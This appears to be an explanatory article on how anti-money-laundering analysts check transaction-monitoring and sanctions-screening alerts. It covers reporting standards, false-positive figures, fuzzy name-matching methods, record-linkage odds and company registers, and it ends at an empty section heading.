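# How anti-money-laundering analysts check automated alerts against public information

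## What an alert is and what the analyst has to decide

Banks, brokers and other financial institutions must by law monitor their customers' payments for signs of money laundering and report activity that looks suspicious to the authorities. Software does most of the monitoring. It raises an alert when a customer, a payment or a name match may need investigation, and an analyst then decides whether there is anything the institution has to report. The institution's own files often don't contain enough to decide this, so the analyst turns to open-source information, which is anything a person may lawfully obtain from outside the institution, free or paid, such as company registers, court records, sanctions lists and newspapers. This check of whether an alert is right is called alert validation.

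Money laundering is making the proceeds of crime look like lawful money. It is usually described in three stages. Criminals first get the money into the financial system (placement), then move it around until its origin is hard to follow (layering), then take it back in a form that looks legitimate, such as a house or company income (integration). Real schemes are often simpler. PwC's *Towards Better Transaction Monitoring* (2019) describes a Romanian syndicate in Australia that used foreign transfers to pay for drugs and send the profits home. One member used several banks and remittance agents, kept every transfer below the A$10,000 threshold for compulsory reporting, and gave different addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth at different counters. Reports from the institutions helped the authorities break up the group, and the man went to prison for more than seven years. Nobody knows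 how much money is laundered worldwide, but the most quoted estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, is 2 to 5 percent of the world's economic output.

### From the software to a report

Alerts come from two kinds of software. Transaction monitoring software checks customers' payments against rules or statistical models. Screening software checks names against sanctions lists, lists of public officials and news archives. It searches the news archives for adverse media, meaning published reports that link a person or company to crime or other relevant wrongdoing.

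In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) describes how the industry handles monitoring alerts, drawing on 63 interviews and his seven years in financial-crime work at the bank HSBC. Payment data usually reach the software in daily, weekly or monthly batches, so the analyst is nearly always looking at money that has already moved. In a large bank, up to three levels of staff then review the alert. The first level does a short review, closing obvious false positives (alerts on activity that turns out to need no report) and escalating the rest. The second tests whether there are real grounds for concern, and the third investigates at length and advises the bank's reporting officer whether to file a report. Staff at any level can close the alert.

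Large offshore teams of recent graduates often handle the first two levels, with little more than the bank's customer files and the internet. A former investigator told Redhead that first-level work was "like drinking from a fire hose". The third level has more experienced people, more time and more databases.

The US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives these reports, divided the same process into six stages in a May 2020 notice. An institution maintains its monitoring system, reviews the alerts, turns those it doesn't dismiss into cases, reviews each case, documents any decision not to report, and files reports on the remaining cases. Each is a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential document that some countries call a suspicious transaction report (STR). Some alerts never reach an analyst. An institution may set a promotion threshold, a risk score that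 an alert must reach before a person investigates it, or allow automatic closure, in which software closes the alert without anyone reading it.

Not long ago, analysts still handled the alerts that reached them mostly by hand. WorkFusion's *2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey and Report* (2026) describes the initial monitoring as largely automated and the investigating and filing as largely manual. WorkFusion sells software to automate the manual part, so it has an interest in emphasizing this contrast, but Redhead's interviewees gave much the same account.

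### What the analyst finds on the screen

The simplest alert is triggered by a rule, which might cover several cash deposits in one week, each just under $10,000. Banks combine such rules with value thresholds and vary them by type of customer. If the underlying data are sound, the analyst knows that the payments met the rule's conditions, but not why. A restaurant that banks its takings every evening can meet them, and so can a drug dealer. The existence of the rule doesn't prove much either, because banks choose their rules from a mixture of risk assessment and what Redhead calls "industry lore", and one specialist described setting them as "a shot in the dark".

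A rule generates a screening alert when two names are similar enough to pass a set limit. That similarity is only weak evidence that the names belong to the same person. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 US banks by their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, the median rate of true matches in sanctions screening was 0.00004 percent, or one in 2.5 million.

A risk score is harder to interpret. In the most common design, engineers train a model on old alerts that analysts have already sorted, and the score measures how closely a new alert resembles those that ended in a report. A score of 0.9 is therefore at best a 90 percent chance that past analysts would have reported the activity, not a 90 percent chance that it is money laundering. Many scores only rank alerts and are not probabilities. Other models measure how far a customer's activity differs from their past habits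 or from those of similar customers. These models can show that activity is unusual, but a person still has to find out whether it is suspicious, as one of the specialists Redhead interviewed pointed out about models that look for new patterns without labelled examples.

An alert can also include a written conclusion, which a language model generates from the file and perhaps from a web search. For example, it might say that the customer's main supplier is a Cypriot company, that a court convicted the company's director of fraud in 2019, and that the alert should go to the next level. Unlike a fired rule, this conclusion depends on several claims about the world. The supplier must be that company, the director must be the person convicted, the conviction must have happened, and it must be relevant to the payments. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and the text would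 read equally well. This makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a serious problem. The remedy is an independent check, based on evidence and judgement that do not come from the output under review, so rereading the model's summary and finding it sensible does not count.

Such text may also add to the number of reports. Richards, an industry specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters, predicts that AI agents will lead to more SARs, but "not necessarily better" ones.

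### The test for reporting

Under section 1020.320 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a US bank must generally report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things. The first is that the money comes from crime or the transaction serves to disguise such money. The second is that the customer arranged the transaction to evade the reporting laws, for instance by splitting up cash deposits. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

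European Union law sets a very similar standard. Article 33 of the 2015 anti-money-laundering directive requires an institution to report when it "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" that funds of any amount are the proceeds of criminal activity or are linked to terrorist financing. A 2024 regulation keeps this wording and will replace the article from July 2027.

These reporting standards are far below proof of a crime. A criminal court requires guilt beyond reasonable doubt and a civil court normally requires the claim to be more likely than not, but a bank may have to report activity it thinks is probably innocent. The US statute behind the rule, cited in FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024), refers only to a "possible violation of law or regulation". The Bank Policy Institute says SARs are "not reflections of guilt".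 Under the last of the US grounds, the analyst doesn't need a theory of which crime took place, because the lack of a reasonable explanation is enough. Where the rule says "reason to suspect", a bank can't defend itself by saying that none of its staff were suspicious if the facts in front of them should have made them so.

The analyst has to decide whether an honest explanation accounts for what happened and whether the evidence for it is good enough to rely on, not whether the customer is a launderer. The law is vague about exactly where suspicion begins. Redhead found that the international standards do not define it and that banks set the threshold according to their own attitudes. Some want nearly conclusive evidence, while others accept a pattern that is merely consistent with laundering. A bank that has recently been in trouble with its supervisor tends to report more to protect itself.

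### How many alerts, and how long each one takes

US institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). There is no matching official count of alerts. The best large figure still comes from the Bank Policy Institute, whose 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts (4 percent). FinCEN cautions that the banks counted only money-laundering alerts but included fraud cases among their SARs, so the share of those alerts that led to a report must have been a little lower.

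Most of the people Redhead interviewed gave similar estimates, of 2 to 10 percent, though a few claimed 20 to 30 percent. Rates differ widely between kinds of banking. He cites a survey by the accounting firm EY that put them at 0.2 percent of alerts in capital markets, 1 percent in wealth management, 5 percent for corporate customers and 14 percent for retail customers. EY (2018) also found no improvement in these rates since 2014. Referrals by a bank's own counter staff lead to a report far more often, perhaps 50 to 60 percent of the time, presumably because a person has already asked whether the activity makes sense. The rate is also higher once an alert has become a full case. Banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed reports on 42 percent of cases.

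The evidence on time per alert is weaker. FinCEN estimates 20 minutes for reviewing a case and 25 for documenting a decision not to file. Its overall figure of 1.98 hours per SAR excludes the earlier work on alerts because it had no detailed data on that work. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) counted all work from the first look at an alert to quality control, including alerts that did not lead to a SAR, and found that 15 large banks spent 21.41 staff hours per SAR.

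Dividing 21.41 hours by 25 alerts per report gives about fifty minutes an alert. This estimate is rough, because the two surveys are years apart and cover different banks, and the fraud cases in the older one raise it. The average also includes long investigations, so a typical first-level review must be much shorter. The market-research firm Liminal reported in 2026 that 53 percent of banks spend an hour or more per alert and a quarter spend at least four hours. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the others unless the banks were thinking of whole investigations.

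### Where "90 to 95 percent false positives" comes from

Almost everyone who writes about monitoring software repeats that 90 to 95 percent of its alerts are false positives. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on the site of Columbia University's school of international affairs, gives this range as the average for most systems in use. In *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post for a software vendor, Furst (2017) attributes the figure to a PwC report. That report is very probably *From Source to Surveillance* (September 2010), the only PwC paper Redhead lists among his sources for false-positive rates. Redhead presents the rates as industry estimates, and his other sources are EY, Bain and McKinsey, which, like PwC, advise banks.

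The 95 percent figure can be compared with a survey from the same year. For the *Global AML Insight Series* (2010), Ernst & Young and ACAMS, the professional body for anti-money-laundering specialists, asked just over 50 institutions what share of their alerts was productive. The average answer was 24 percent, which would make 76 percent unproductive. But a few very high answers raised that average, and more than half the institutions said 10 percent or less, meaning that at least 90 percent of their alerts were unproductive. The survey counted an alert as productive if it deserved an investigation, whatever the investigation found. The answers would presumably have been lower if the survey had asked about alerts that led to a report.

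Most later estimates of the false-positive rate fall in a similar range. Redhead reports that published figures run from 70 to 95 percent and that most of his interviewees put the rate at 80 to 90 percent. Liminal is the exception, with only 26 percent of banks reporting a rate above 40 percent. Better software could explain part of the difference, but probably not much. Redhead's sources thought machine learning could remove 40 to 50 percent of false positives. If 95 of every 100 alerts are false and software removes half of the false ones, about 90 percent of the remaining alerts are still false. Liminal's lower figure seems more likely to reflect a different definition of "false positive".

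The old figure is still a fair rough description of how many monitoring alerts end without a report at many banks, especially those with rule-based systems. It is not a measured error rate, and current evidence is not enough to derive one from it.

### Why a closed alert is not a known false positive

The industry counts false positives by what analysts decide, even when they decide wrongly. In PwC's chart of the standard process, an alert that the analyst considers not suspicious is "treated as a false positive" and gets no further work. Redhead likewise defines the false-positive rate as the proportion of alerts that investigators deem neither unusual nor suspicious. If an analyst closes an alert on a real launderer, the statistics therefore include it as a false positive. It is actually a missed case, meaning reportable activity that the software never flagged or that someone wrongly closed.

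In most other kinds of detection, people eventually find out whether a suspicion was right. A customer whose card a thief has used will ring the bank. But "launderers don't leave a calling card," a European specialist told Redhead. Filing a SAR doesn't settle the question either, because the bank typically "hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* similarly complains that the usual marks of a good report, such as clear writing and correctly ticked boxes, can all be judged on the day of filing, before any investigator has used it.

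The limited feedback that banks get on their SARs is hard to interpret. Banks in the 2018 survey that kept records reported that a median of 4 percent of their SARs drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The rest may still have been sound and useful, because investigators can read a report without telling the bank. Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025, and 11.7 percent of the investigations that the criminal branch of the US tax service opened that year began with a report from that system, usually a SAR. These figures show that reports are useful to investigators, but a bank can't tell from them which of its own decisions were right, and it can learn almost nothing from them about the alerts it closed.

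Institutions therefore measure accuracy against the decisions of other analysts. A senior reviewer re-reads a sample of closed alerts, or a look-back team searches old alerts and transactions for activity the bank should have reported. If the reviewer agrees with 98 closures out of 100, the bank may call this 98 percent accuracy, but it has measured agreement between two people with the same files and training, and quite possibly the same blind spots. A model trained on past closures has the same problem. This is a strong reason to bring in evidence that neither the analysts nor the model have seen.

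### One alert, the whole system, and the view from a single bank

Alert validation is easy to confuse with model validation, which tests the system that raises the alerts. Model validators check whether the data arrive complete, the thresholds are sensible and the same input gives the same result each time. A system can pass these tests and still flag an innocent restaurant, and even a badly tuned system can flag a real launderer. So the analyst has to decide each alert on the facts of the case, and can't close it just because the system is known to be noisy or escalate it just because the system has passed its tests.

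Many of those facts lie outside the bank. A bank sees its own customer's account in detail, but at the other end of a payment it often has little more than a name, an account number and a line of text. In the Australian case, a remittance agent saw a few modest transfers, and the pattern appeared only when someone put the agents' records together. Privacy law limits how far banks can combine their records with each other. US institutions may share information under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025 mentioned it, a little over 1 percent.

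Public sources can show the analyst whether the company at the other end of a transaction exists, what it does and when it was founded, but not what is in another bank's ledger. They sometimes name the company's beneficial owner, meaning the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The analyst can also use them to check what the customer says. PwC describes a bank that lost its licence in Singapore over the 1MDB corruption scandal, in which billions disappeared from a Malaysian state fund. One of the bank's clients had explained a $20 million deposit as a "gift", and the bank had accepted this without asking further.

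## Reading the alert and confirming whom it concerns

Most people and businesses have left some trace online, so an analyst who goes straight from an alert to a search engine will nearly always find something. Whether the result matters depends on two earlier steps. The analyst first works out exactly what was flagged and compares it with what the bank already knows. The analyst then confirms that the person or company in an outside record is the customer or the other party to the payment. A mistaken identity undermines all the work that follows, since even a certified court judgment is no use if the defendant was someone else.

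### One alert, several claims

In the invented alert about a Cypriot supplier, the customer is a small furniture importer. On 3 March the importer paid the supplier €48,000, four times its largest earlier payment. According to the alert, a court convicted the supplier's director of fraud in 2019.

The analyst first lists who may be involved, in this case the importer, the supplier, the supplier's director and the defendant in the 2019 trial. The alert treats the director and the defendant as the same man, but nobody has confirmed this yet. The analyst then checks the ledger to see whether the money went out and to which account, because a monitoring rule can count a returned payment as spending, or a transfer between the customer's own accounts as money leaving. To judge whether the payment is unusual, the analyst compares it with the customer's history. A payment four times the largest earlier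 one means a lot for a firm with ten years of steady invoices, but very little for one that opened its account in November.

The analyst also needs an innocent explanation that would fit, and usually has to think of one because alerts rarely include it. The importer might have placed a large order before the summer, or paid several late invoices together. A large order would leave a bigger invoice, a shipping document and, some weeks later, more money coming in from sales. If the invoices were late, the records would show earlier months in which the firm paid the supplier too little. The analyst can't test an explanation that would leave no trace, so it shouldn't count for much.

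Splitting the alert into separate claims also shows how much of it still holds if one claim is wrong. If the director turns out to be a different man, all that remains is one large payment to a furniture supplier, which the bank can probably explain from its own records.

### The bank's own file first

Analysts should read the bank's own records on the customer before searching outside sources. These records normally include what the customer said about the business when opening the account, how much money the bank expected to see and from where, copies of identity documents, and the history of earlier alerts.

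The best way to judge whether a payment is unusual is to compare it with the activity the customer told the bank to expect. If the importer said it would pay the Cypriot supplier up to €60,000 a quarter, the payment is large compared with the firm's history but within what it announced, and the analyst can concentrate the search on the supplier and its director. If the file describes a furniture shop that buys only from local workshops, the analyst needs to find out why the firm has a Cypriot supplier at all. Customer profiles go out of date, so a mismatch may only mean that nobody has updated the file since the business grew.

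Earlier alerts help if the analyst reads the evidence as well as the decision. If a colleague closed an alert on the same supplier last autumn after seeing an invoice and a customs declaration, the analyst can compare the new payment with those documents. A closure note containing only "in line with business" gives the next analyst no evidence to compare. Several closures in a row can even be a reason for concern, since payments that look harmless one at a time may form a pattern.

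The file also contains the details the analyst needs to search public sources: full legal name, former names, date and place of birth, addresses, and company number. The bank usually has most of these for the customer, but the analyst often has very little information with which to identify the payee.

### How software compares names

In August 2026 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers American sanctions, added an Iranian man to its main list. OFAC's *Counter Terrorism and Iran-related Designations; Counter Narcotics Designations Removals* (2026) spells his name both Saeed Ghasempour and Sa'id Ghasempur, and also gives it in Arabic script. It lists his birth date as 10 February 1980 and his birthplace as Babol. The two Latin spellings are transliterations of the same Arabic-script name. An exact-text search would match a customer whose passport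 has either spelling, because both are on the list, but would miss one whose passport has "Qasempour".

Screening software uses fuzzy matching to find names that are nearly the same. One common method, edit distance, counts how many letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Turning Ghasempour into Ghasempur takes one deletion. Phonetic codes compare names by sound. The best known, Soundex, keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and turns the next consonants into digits for groups of similar sounds. Ghasempour and Ghasempur both become G251, but Qasempour becomes Q251, so Soundex alone would miss it. To handle differences in name order, some programs sort the words alphabetically before comparing them, so that "Ghasempour Saeed" and "Saeed Ghasempour" become identical. Others compare the shared words separately, so that a missing middle name makes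 little difference.

OFAC's free search tool combines several of these methods. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, a page of questions and answers archived in 2020, the tool compares the whole name using a formula called Jaro-Winkler, then splits the name into parts and compares each part using both Jaro-Winkler and Soundex. The user sees the higher of the whole-name and part-by-part results.

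Jaro-Winkler gives a score between 0 and 1. Two letters count as matching if they are the same and stand in roughly the same position. If *m* letters match, the names have *a* and *b* letters, and *t* is half the number of matching letters that are out of order, the first part of the score is

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

Winkler's addition raises the Jaro score, J, for names that begin with the same letters, because people make fewer errors at the start of a word. If the first *p* letters match, counting at most four, the final score is J + 0.1 × *p* × (1 − J).

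Ghasempour (ten letters) and Ghasempur (nine) have nine matching letters, all in the same order, so J is (0.9 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.967. Their first four letters agree, which raises the score to 0.98. The first names, Saeed and Said, have only three matching letters, so J is 0.783, and their two shared opening letters raise the score to 0.83. Soundex failed to match Qasempour with Ghasempour, but the pair scores 0.90 by this method, which is why the tool uses more than one.

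These scores are for the formula, not the current tool, to which OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021 (*What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*, 2021). Commercial products combine the same methods in different ways. *Sample screening hit*, by the screening vendor Salv, gives an example in which "rafiq" and "rafik" score 0.9232, compared with 0.92 under plain Jaro-Winkler, and then averages the scores of the separate name parts. An analyst who moves to another bank therefore can't assume that a score of 90 means the same thing there.

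### Too loose or too tight

The bank chooses how similar two names must be before the software raises an alert, but no threshold works well for every name. Li and Lima are different surnames, yet they score 0.87 on Jaro-Winkler, higher than the two spellings of Saeed. A threshold of 0.85 would flag Li and Lima but miss the match between the spellings of Saeed. *What's in a name?*, a conference abstract on data matching at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, reports that the formula gives inflated scores when one of the names is very short.

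Allen and Hatfield (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, measured the trade-off for companies in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and used a language model to write near-copies, some meant to be the same entity and some a different one. For the listed NPC International, "N.P.C. Int'l" was the same company and "NVC International" was not. Edit distance rates the wrong company as the closer match because its name is one change away, while the right one is twelve away. Across the test, standard fuzzy methods gave true and false near-copies similar scores on average. Raising the score needed for an alert from 80 to 95 out of 100 made the alerts more accurate, but the methods then found a much smaller share of the real matches.

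Some name mismatches are easy to fix. Software can replace "Int'l" with "International" before comparing names, but a similar rule for "St." could introduce errors because it can mean either street or saint. In one test, language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives and 11 percent more true matches than the best fuzzy method. They were also more than ten thousand times slower, and the test did not include personal names, which are harder to match. Language models also make identity errors, which matter most when an AI agent does the searching.

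Screening software misses personal names from other alphabets most often. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, created 1,200 fictional customers from real people on the British and EU sanctions lists, writing their names as a Turkish bank might record them. With the match threshold set at 85 out of 100, fuzzy matching found every customer under an exact name, a listed alias or a changed word order, and 99 percent of those with typing errors. It found only 69 percent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second method, which compares names using numerical representations from a language model, raised this to 74 percent. The customers are synthetic and each group has only 200 names, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Analysts can't correct these misses because they never receive an alert.

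Two different people can have the same name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They also share a country and a sanctions programme, and a matching program in production use gave the pair a score of 0.98. Only their identity numbers, fathers' names and home towns showed that they were two people, so adjusting the name score would not have helped.

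OFAC (2014) does not recommend how closely a name must match a sanctions list entry to trigger an alert, and leaves each institution to decide based on its own risks. Most banks prefer a loose threshold because missing a sanctioned person can bring a penalty even if nobody meant to break the law. A loose threshold produces many false positives, which the analyst then has to sort out.

### The published steps for a name match

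OFAC has published a six-step procedure for checking alerts, which it rewrote in September 2026. The analyst first establishes what the alert is about, because screening products search many lists besides OFAC's, including the FBI's most-wanted list and the bank's internal ones, and a match on one of those has different consequences. In the second step, the analyst separates names from places and governments. For example, an alert on the word "Cuba" may concern the Cuban state or Cuba Street in Wellington.

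In the third step, the analyst opens the complete list entry and compares every detail in it with what the bank knows about its customer: full name, aliases, nationality, passport and tax numbers, date and place of birth, and address. If the bank has little information, OFAC suggests asking for more, such as a birth certificate or company registration papers. A lack of similarities, such as when only the surname agrees or the birth dates differ, suggests that the match is not valid. An identical address is weak evidence of a match, because many businesses can register at one address. If the listed person is famous, news photographs may be enough to show that the customer is someone else. If the bank can reasonably rule out the match, it may go ahead with the payment.

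If several details agree and nothing rules out the match, the fourth step is to treat the match as likely and check whether a licence or exemption covers the transaction. The last two steps deal with freezing or rejecting the payment and with records and reports.

The older version of OFAC's guidance worked more like a flow chart. If only one of two or more names matched, the analyst did not have "a valid match". If there were a number of similarities, the analyst was to call OFAC's hotline. In *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015), OFAC also recommended that institutions without an exact match generally talk to it before blocking a payment. Under the 2026 text, OFAC no longer confirms matches or false positives, so institutions have to weigh the evidence themselves, and their reasons for clearing a name matter more than before.

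The comparison depends on the list entry containing identifying details, which older entries often lack. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 people and organisations from its main list and added identifying details to 22 entries. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* says that some of the removed entries had too little information for effective screening.

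*Sanctions Screening Guidance*, published in January 2019 by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes an alert as "not, by itself, an indication of sanctions risk". A date of birth or an address can help analysts tell a true match from a false one, though in payments an address is more relevant to sanctions on whole countries or regions. The group does not expect banks to screen for weak aliases, which are nicknames and other labels so broad that they would match almost anyone, such as "Ahmed the Tall". It also asks banks to decide in advance how analysts should resolve an alert when information is missing or unreliable. OFAC's steps offer little help in that situation, which is normal with news stories.

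### What a matching detail is worth

In *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (2006), William Winkler, the US Census Bureau statistician whose name is on the formula above, sets out the standard method for deciding how much weight to give a matching birth year or city. For each detail, the analyst divides the probability of agreement if the two records belong to the same person by the probability of agreement if they belong to different people. The higher the result, the more strongly the agreement favours a match. Agreement is therefore strong evidence when strangers rarely share the detail, and nearly worthless when half the population shares it.

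Suppose a newspaper reports that police have charged a man with money laundering, and a customer has the same name. If 2,000 people have this name, including the man in the story, and the analyst knows nothing else yet, the odds that he is the customer are 1 to 1,999.

The story gives a birth year, and it is the customer's. If a randomly chosen namesake would share that year 1 time in 60, the agreement multiplies the odds by 60. The city matches too, which would happen by chance 1 time in 4, so the odds go up by another factor of 4:

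1/1,999 × 60 × 4 = 240/1,999, or about 0.12 to 1

The probability that the customer is the person in the story is about 11 percent. Most people would guess much higher, since name, birth year and city all agree. But of the 1,999 other people with the name, about 33 were born in the same year, and about 8 of those live in the same city, so the customer is one of roughly nine people who fit the story equally well.

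If a court document gives the exact day of birth and that also matches, the case for a true match is much stronger, because a namesake born in the same year would share the day only 1 time in 365. Multiplying the earlier odds of 0.12 by 365 gives about 44 to 1, which raises the probability that it is the same person from about 11 percent to about 98 percent.

The calculation assumes that two records about the same man would always agree, which typing errors make slightly untrue. Multiplying the factors requires a bigger assumption, that the details are independent, so that knowing someone's name and city reveals nothing about his birth year, for example. This is often false. Winkler points out that Martinez is a fairly rare name in Minneapolis and a common one in Los Angeles. First names go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be of similar age. Suppose half of the 2,000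 namesakes live in the customer's city and 1 in 20 of those was born in his year. The same three agreements then give about 2 percent instead of 11, and adding the exact day gives 88 percent instead of 98.

Birthdays are not always evenly spread either. Officials often enter 1 January for people whose births were never registered. If the customer's papers show that date, and so do those of 1 in 10 namesakes, the matching day multiplies the original odds by 10 rather than 365, and the probability of a true match is only about 55 percent. A matching nationality adds almost no evidence if nearly everyone with the name comes from the same country.

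For very common names, even a full date of birth may not identify a single person. Winkler (2005) estimates that a name like John Smith may occur more than 30,000 times, or about 1.5 people per date of birth.

This arithmetic helps an analyst judge which detail to look for next, though no bank expects analysts to do it for each alert, and the inputs would mostly be guesses. At 11 percent, the analyst shouldn't write that police have charged the customer, and shouldn't dismiss the story either, but should look for one more detail that few other people would share.

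### When the article gives no birth date

Newspapers seldom print a date of birth, but they often print an age. If the bank has the customer's full birth date, an age is about as useful as a birth year. A man who was 47 on 10 March 2024 was born between 11 March 1976 and 10 March 1977, so the analyst can check whether the customer's birth date falls in that window. The reporter may have copied the age from an older charge sheet, though, so it is safer to allow an extra year, which makes a match half as informative.

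If the story gives no age, the analyst can compare other details, such as a middle name, an employer, a spouse, a photograph or a company the man owned. The fewer people share a detail, the more it helps. "Businessman" helps little because it fits half the customers who come up in alerts. But suppose the story describes a dentist, the customer is a dentist, and only 1 in 1,000 namesakes would be. In the invented example above, the name, city and profession together would then give odds of 2 to 1 that the two are the same person. A court record or company register may also supply the missing date of birth.

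Evidence against a match deserves as much attention as evidence for it, and the bank's own file is a good place to find it. If the customer's card was used to buy groceries in Lyon on the morning the accused was in a Lisbon courtroom, the two are probably different people, unless someone else was using the card. The customer's date of birth can also rule out a match, for example if the customer was eleven when the fraud took place.

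Under the sample policy in Huyut's test, an analyst could not clear a name just because the birth dates differed slightly, with the day and month swapped, the year off by one, or one digit of the day different. A rule that demanded an exact birth date missed 49 percent of the listed people whom the name search had found. The figure is that high because Huyut deliberately gave half of them a small discrepancy, but it shows that such a rule would miss listed customers whose birth dates were recorded with a clerical error. A difference in nationality was not enough to clear a name either. Smith and colleagues' data support that caution, because they include 12,453 pairs of records that belonged to the same person or organisation but listed entirely different countries.

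A blank field isn't evidence for or against a match. Half the records in that collection have five or fewer fields filled in. If the article has no date and nothing else settles whom it concerns, the identity is unresolved. The analyst can then escalate the alert, or the bank can ask the customer for a document without revealing any suspicion. How far to go depends on what the article alleges, so a week's work is justified for terrorist financing but not for an unpaid parking fine.

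### Companies with similar names

Company names are in some ways harder to match than personal names. Owners choose them, often from the same small stock of words, and a firm in one country can use the name of a firm in another. In Smith and colleagues' data, analysts judged about half of the 175,000 pairs of companies and other organisations to be different entities, compared with 28 percent of the pairs of people. A program had selected these pairs because they looked alike, so the figures describe hard cases rather than companies in general.

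The opposite problem, one business under several names, is just as common. Winkler gives the example of a petrol station that appears in different lists as Main Street Philips Service, as its owner John A Smith at his home address, and as J A S, Inc, care of an accountant in another suburb. No formula for comparing spellings would connect these three entries.

An analyst can settle most of these questions with a registration number and the name of the country whose register issued it. In the invented furniture case, the Cypriot number on the supplier's invoice should match that of the company whose director the alert names. Without a number, the analyst has to identify the company by combining its legal form, founding date, address and directors' names. The legal form matters because "Limited" and "Ltd" mean the same thing, while a parent company and its subsidiary may be separate legal persons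 whose names differ by a single word.

Name matching can't identify every company blocked under sanctions law. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, even if it isn't on any sanctions list. An analyst who correctly concludes that a company is not the listed one may therefore still have to find out who owns it.

### Customers whom the bank wrongly matches

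The first person harmed by a false match has done nothing wrong. *Sanctions screening mini lecture* (Osterrieder, 2026) gives a teaching example in which a customer sends $4,200 abroad, the software scores the name as 87 percent similar to a listed one, and the bank holds the money. An analyst compares birth date, nationality and passport and finds that they are different people. The payment goes out three days later, without compensation. That delay can matter a good deal to a family paying rent or a hospital bill.

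In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, but the dealer refused to sell to him because a TransUnion credit report carried a warning that his name matched one on OFAC's list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although a birth date would have been an obvious further check. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court found that 8,185 people had such warnings in their files, and that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue for damages.

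Allen and Hatfield note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Persian are the most common origins of names on OFAC's lists, and that cleaning up spelling works less well for names from those languages. Customers with such names are likely to set off more false alerts than customers with English names, and an innocent person with a common name may set one off with every foreign payment.

Banks can spare analysts some repeat checks by keeping what the Wolfsberg Group calls "Good Guys" lists, which suppress alerts on customers whom an analyst has already cleared. But OFAC may later add a new alias or a new person with the same name, and the software will then ignore a match that nobody has examined. It is safer to tie each exemption to one customer and one list entry, record the detail that told them apart, and check again whenever either record changes.

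## Searching public records, news and the web

In the invented furniture case, the bank's file can't show whether the Cypriot supplier is a real business or whether its director has a fraud conviction. No single public source covers both questions, and some of the best sources have recently become harder to use.

### Whether to search at all

Many alerts need no outside search. If the ledger shows that the software counted a returned payment as spending, no search result will change the answer. The same is true of a beach café whose cash deposits have risen every August for ten years. The analyst can ask whether any plausible search result would change the decision. In the furniture case it would, because the alert depends on the conviction.

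The Wolfsberg Group's *Negative News Screening FAQs* apply similar reasoning to adverse media. Newspapers rarely write about ordinary retail customers, so a broad search on such a customer mostly finds other people with the same name. Politicians, very rich people and large companies get much more coverage, good and bad, so a broad search on them is more likely to find relevant information. The group accepts that a bank may decide not to search the news for customers where the benefit is negligible or out of proportion to the risk, and suggests that an anti-fraud database may work better for them.

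Authorities have given banks little detailed guidance on media searches. FinCEN told US institutions in 2020 that its due-diligence rule does not require them for every customer. In Britain, the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, an industry body, recommends adverse-media searches as an optional extra measure for higher-risk customers. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that this guidance doesn't prescribe how to search. Banks therefore set most of the limits themselves, and they should do so in advance and in writing so that analysts have a policy reason for skipping a search, beyond saving time.

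### Sanctions lists and company registers

Analysts search sanctions lists first because the search takes seconds and a match can stop the payment. The American, European, British and UN lists differ, so a person missing from one may be on another. Official lists change on the day a government acts, but the copy in a bank's software may be out of date until its next update. Current lists also leave out names that have been removed, so an analyst checking whether someone was under sanctions at the time of a past payment may need the published notices of additions and removals.

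A company register can confirm that a company exists, when it was founded and who its directors are. If the importer claims to have bought from the supplier for eight years but the register shows that the supplier is fourteen months old, the discrepancy needs explaining. But companies supply most of this information themselves, and often late. A private company in Britain has nine months after the end of its financial year to file accounts, so the newest balance sheet on the register can be 21 months old. The registered address is often just the office of the agent who set up the company and hundreds of others.

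Some countries also register beneficial owners. In the British register, Companies House, these include anyone with more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, and anyone who can appoint or remove directors or otherwise influence key decisions (*Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)*, 2026). If five partners each hold a fifth of the shares, none exceeds the percentage threshold, so the register may name none of them.

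Since November 2025, directors and owners have had to prove their identity to the British register. A year later, about 90 percent of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners. The checks make it harder to register an invented person, but they don't prove that the registered person owns the company, because a front man can pass with his own passport.

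### Who may look up a company's owner

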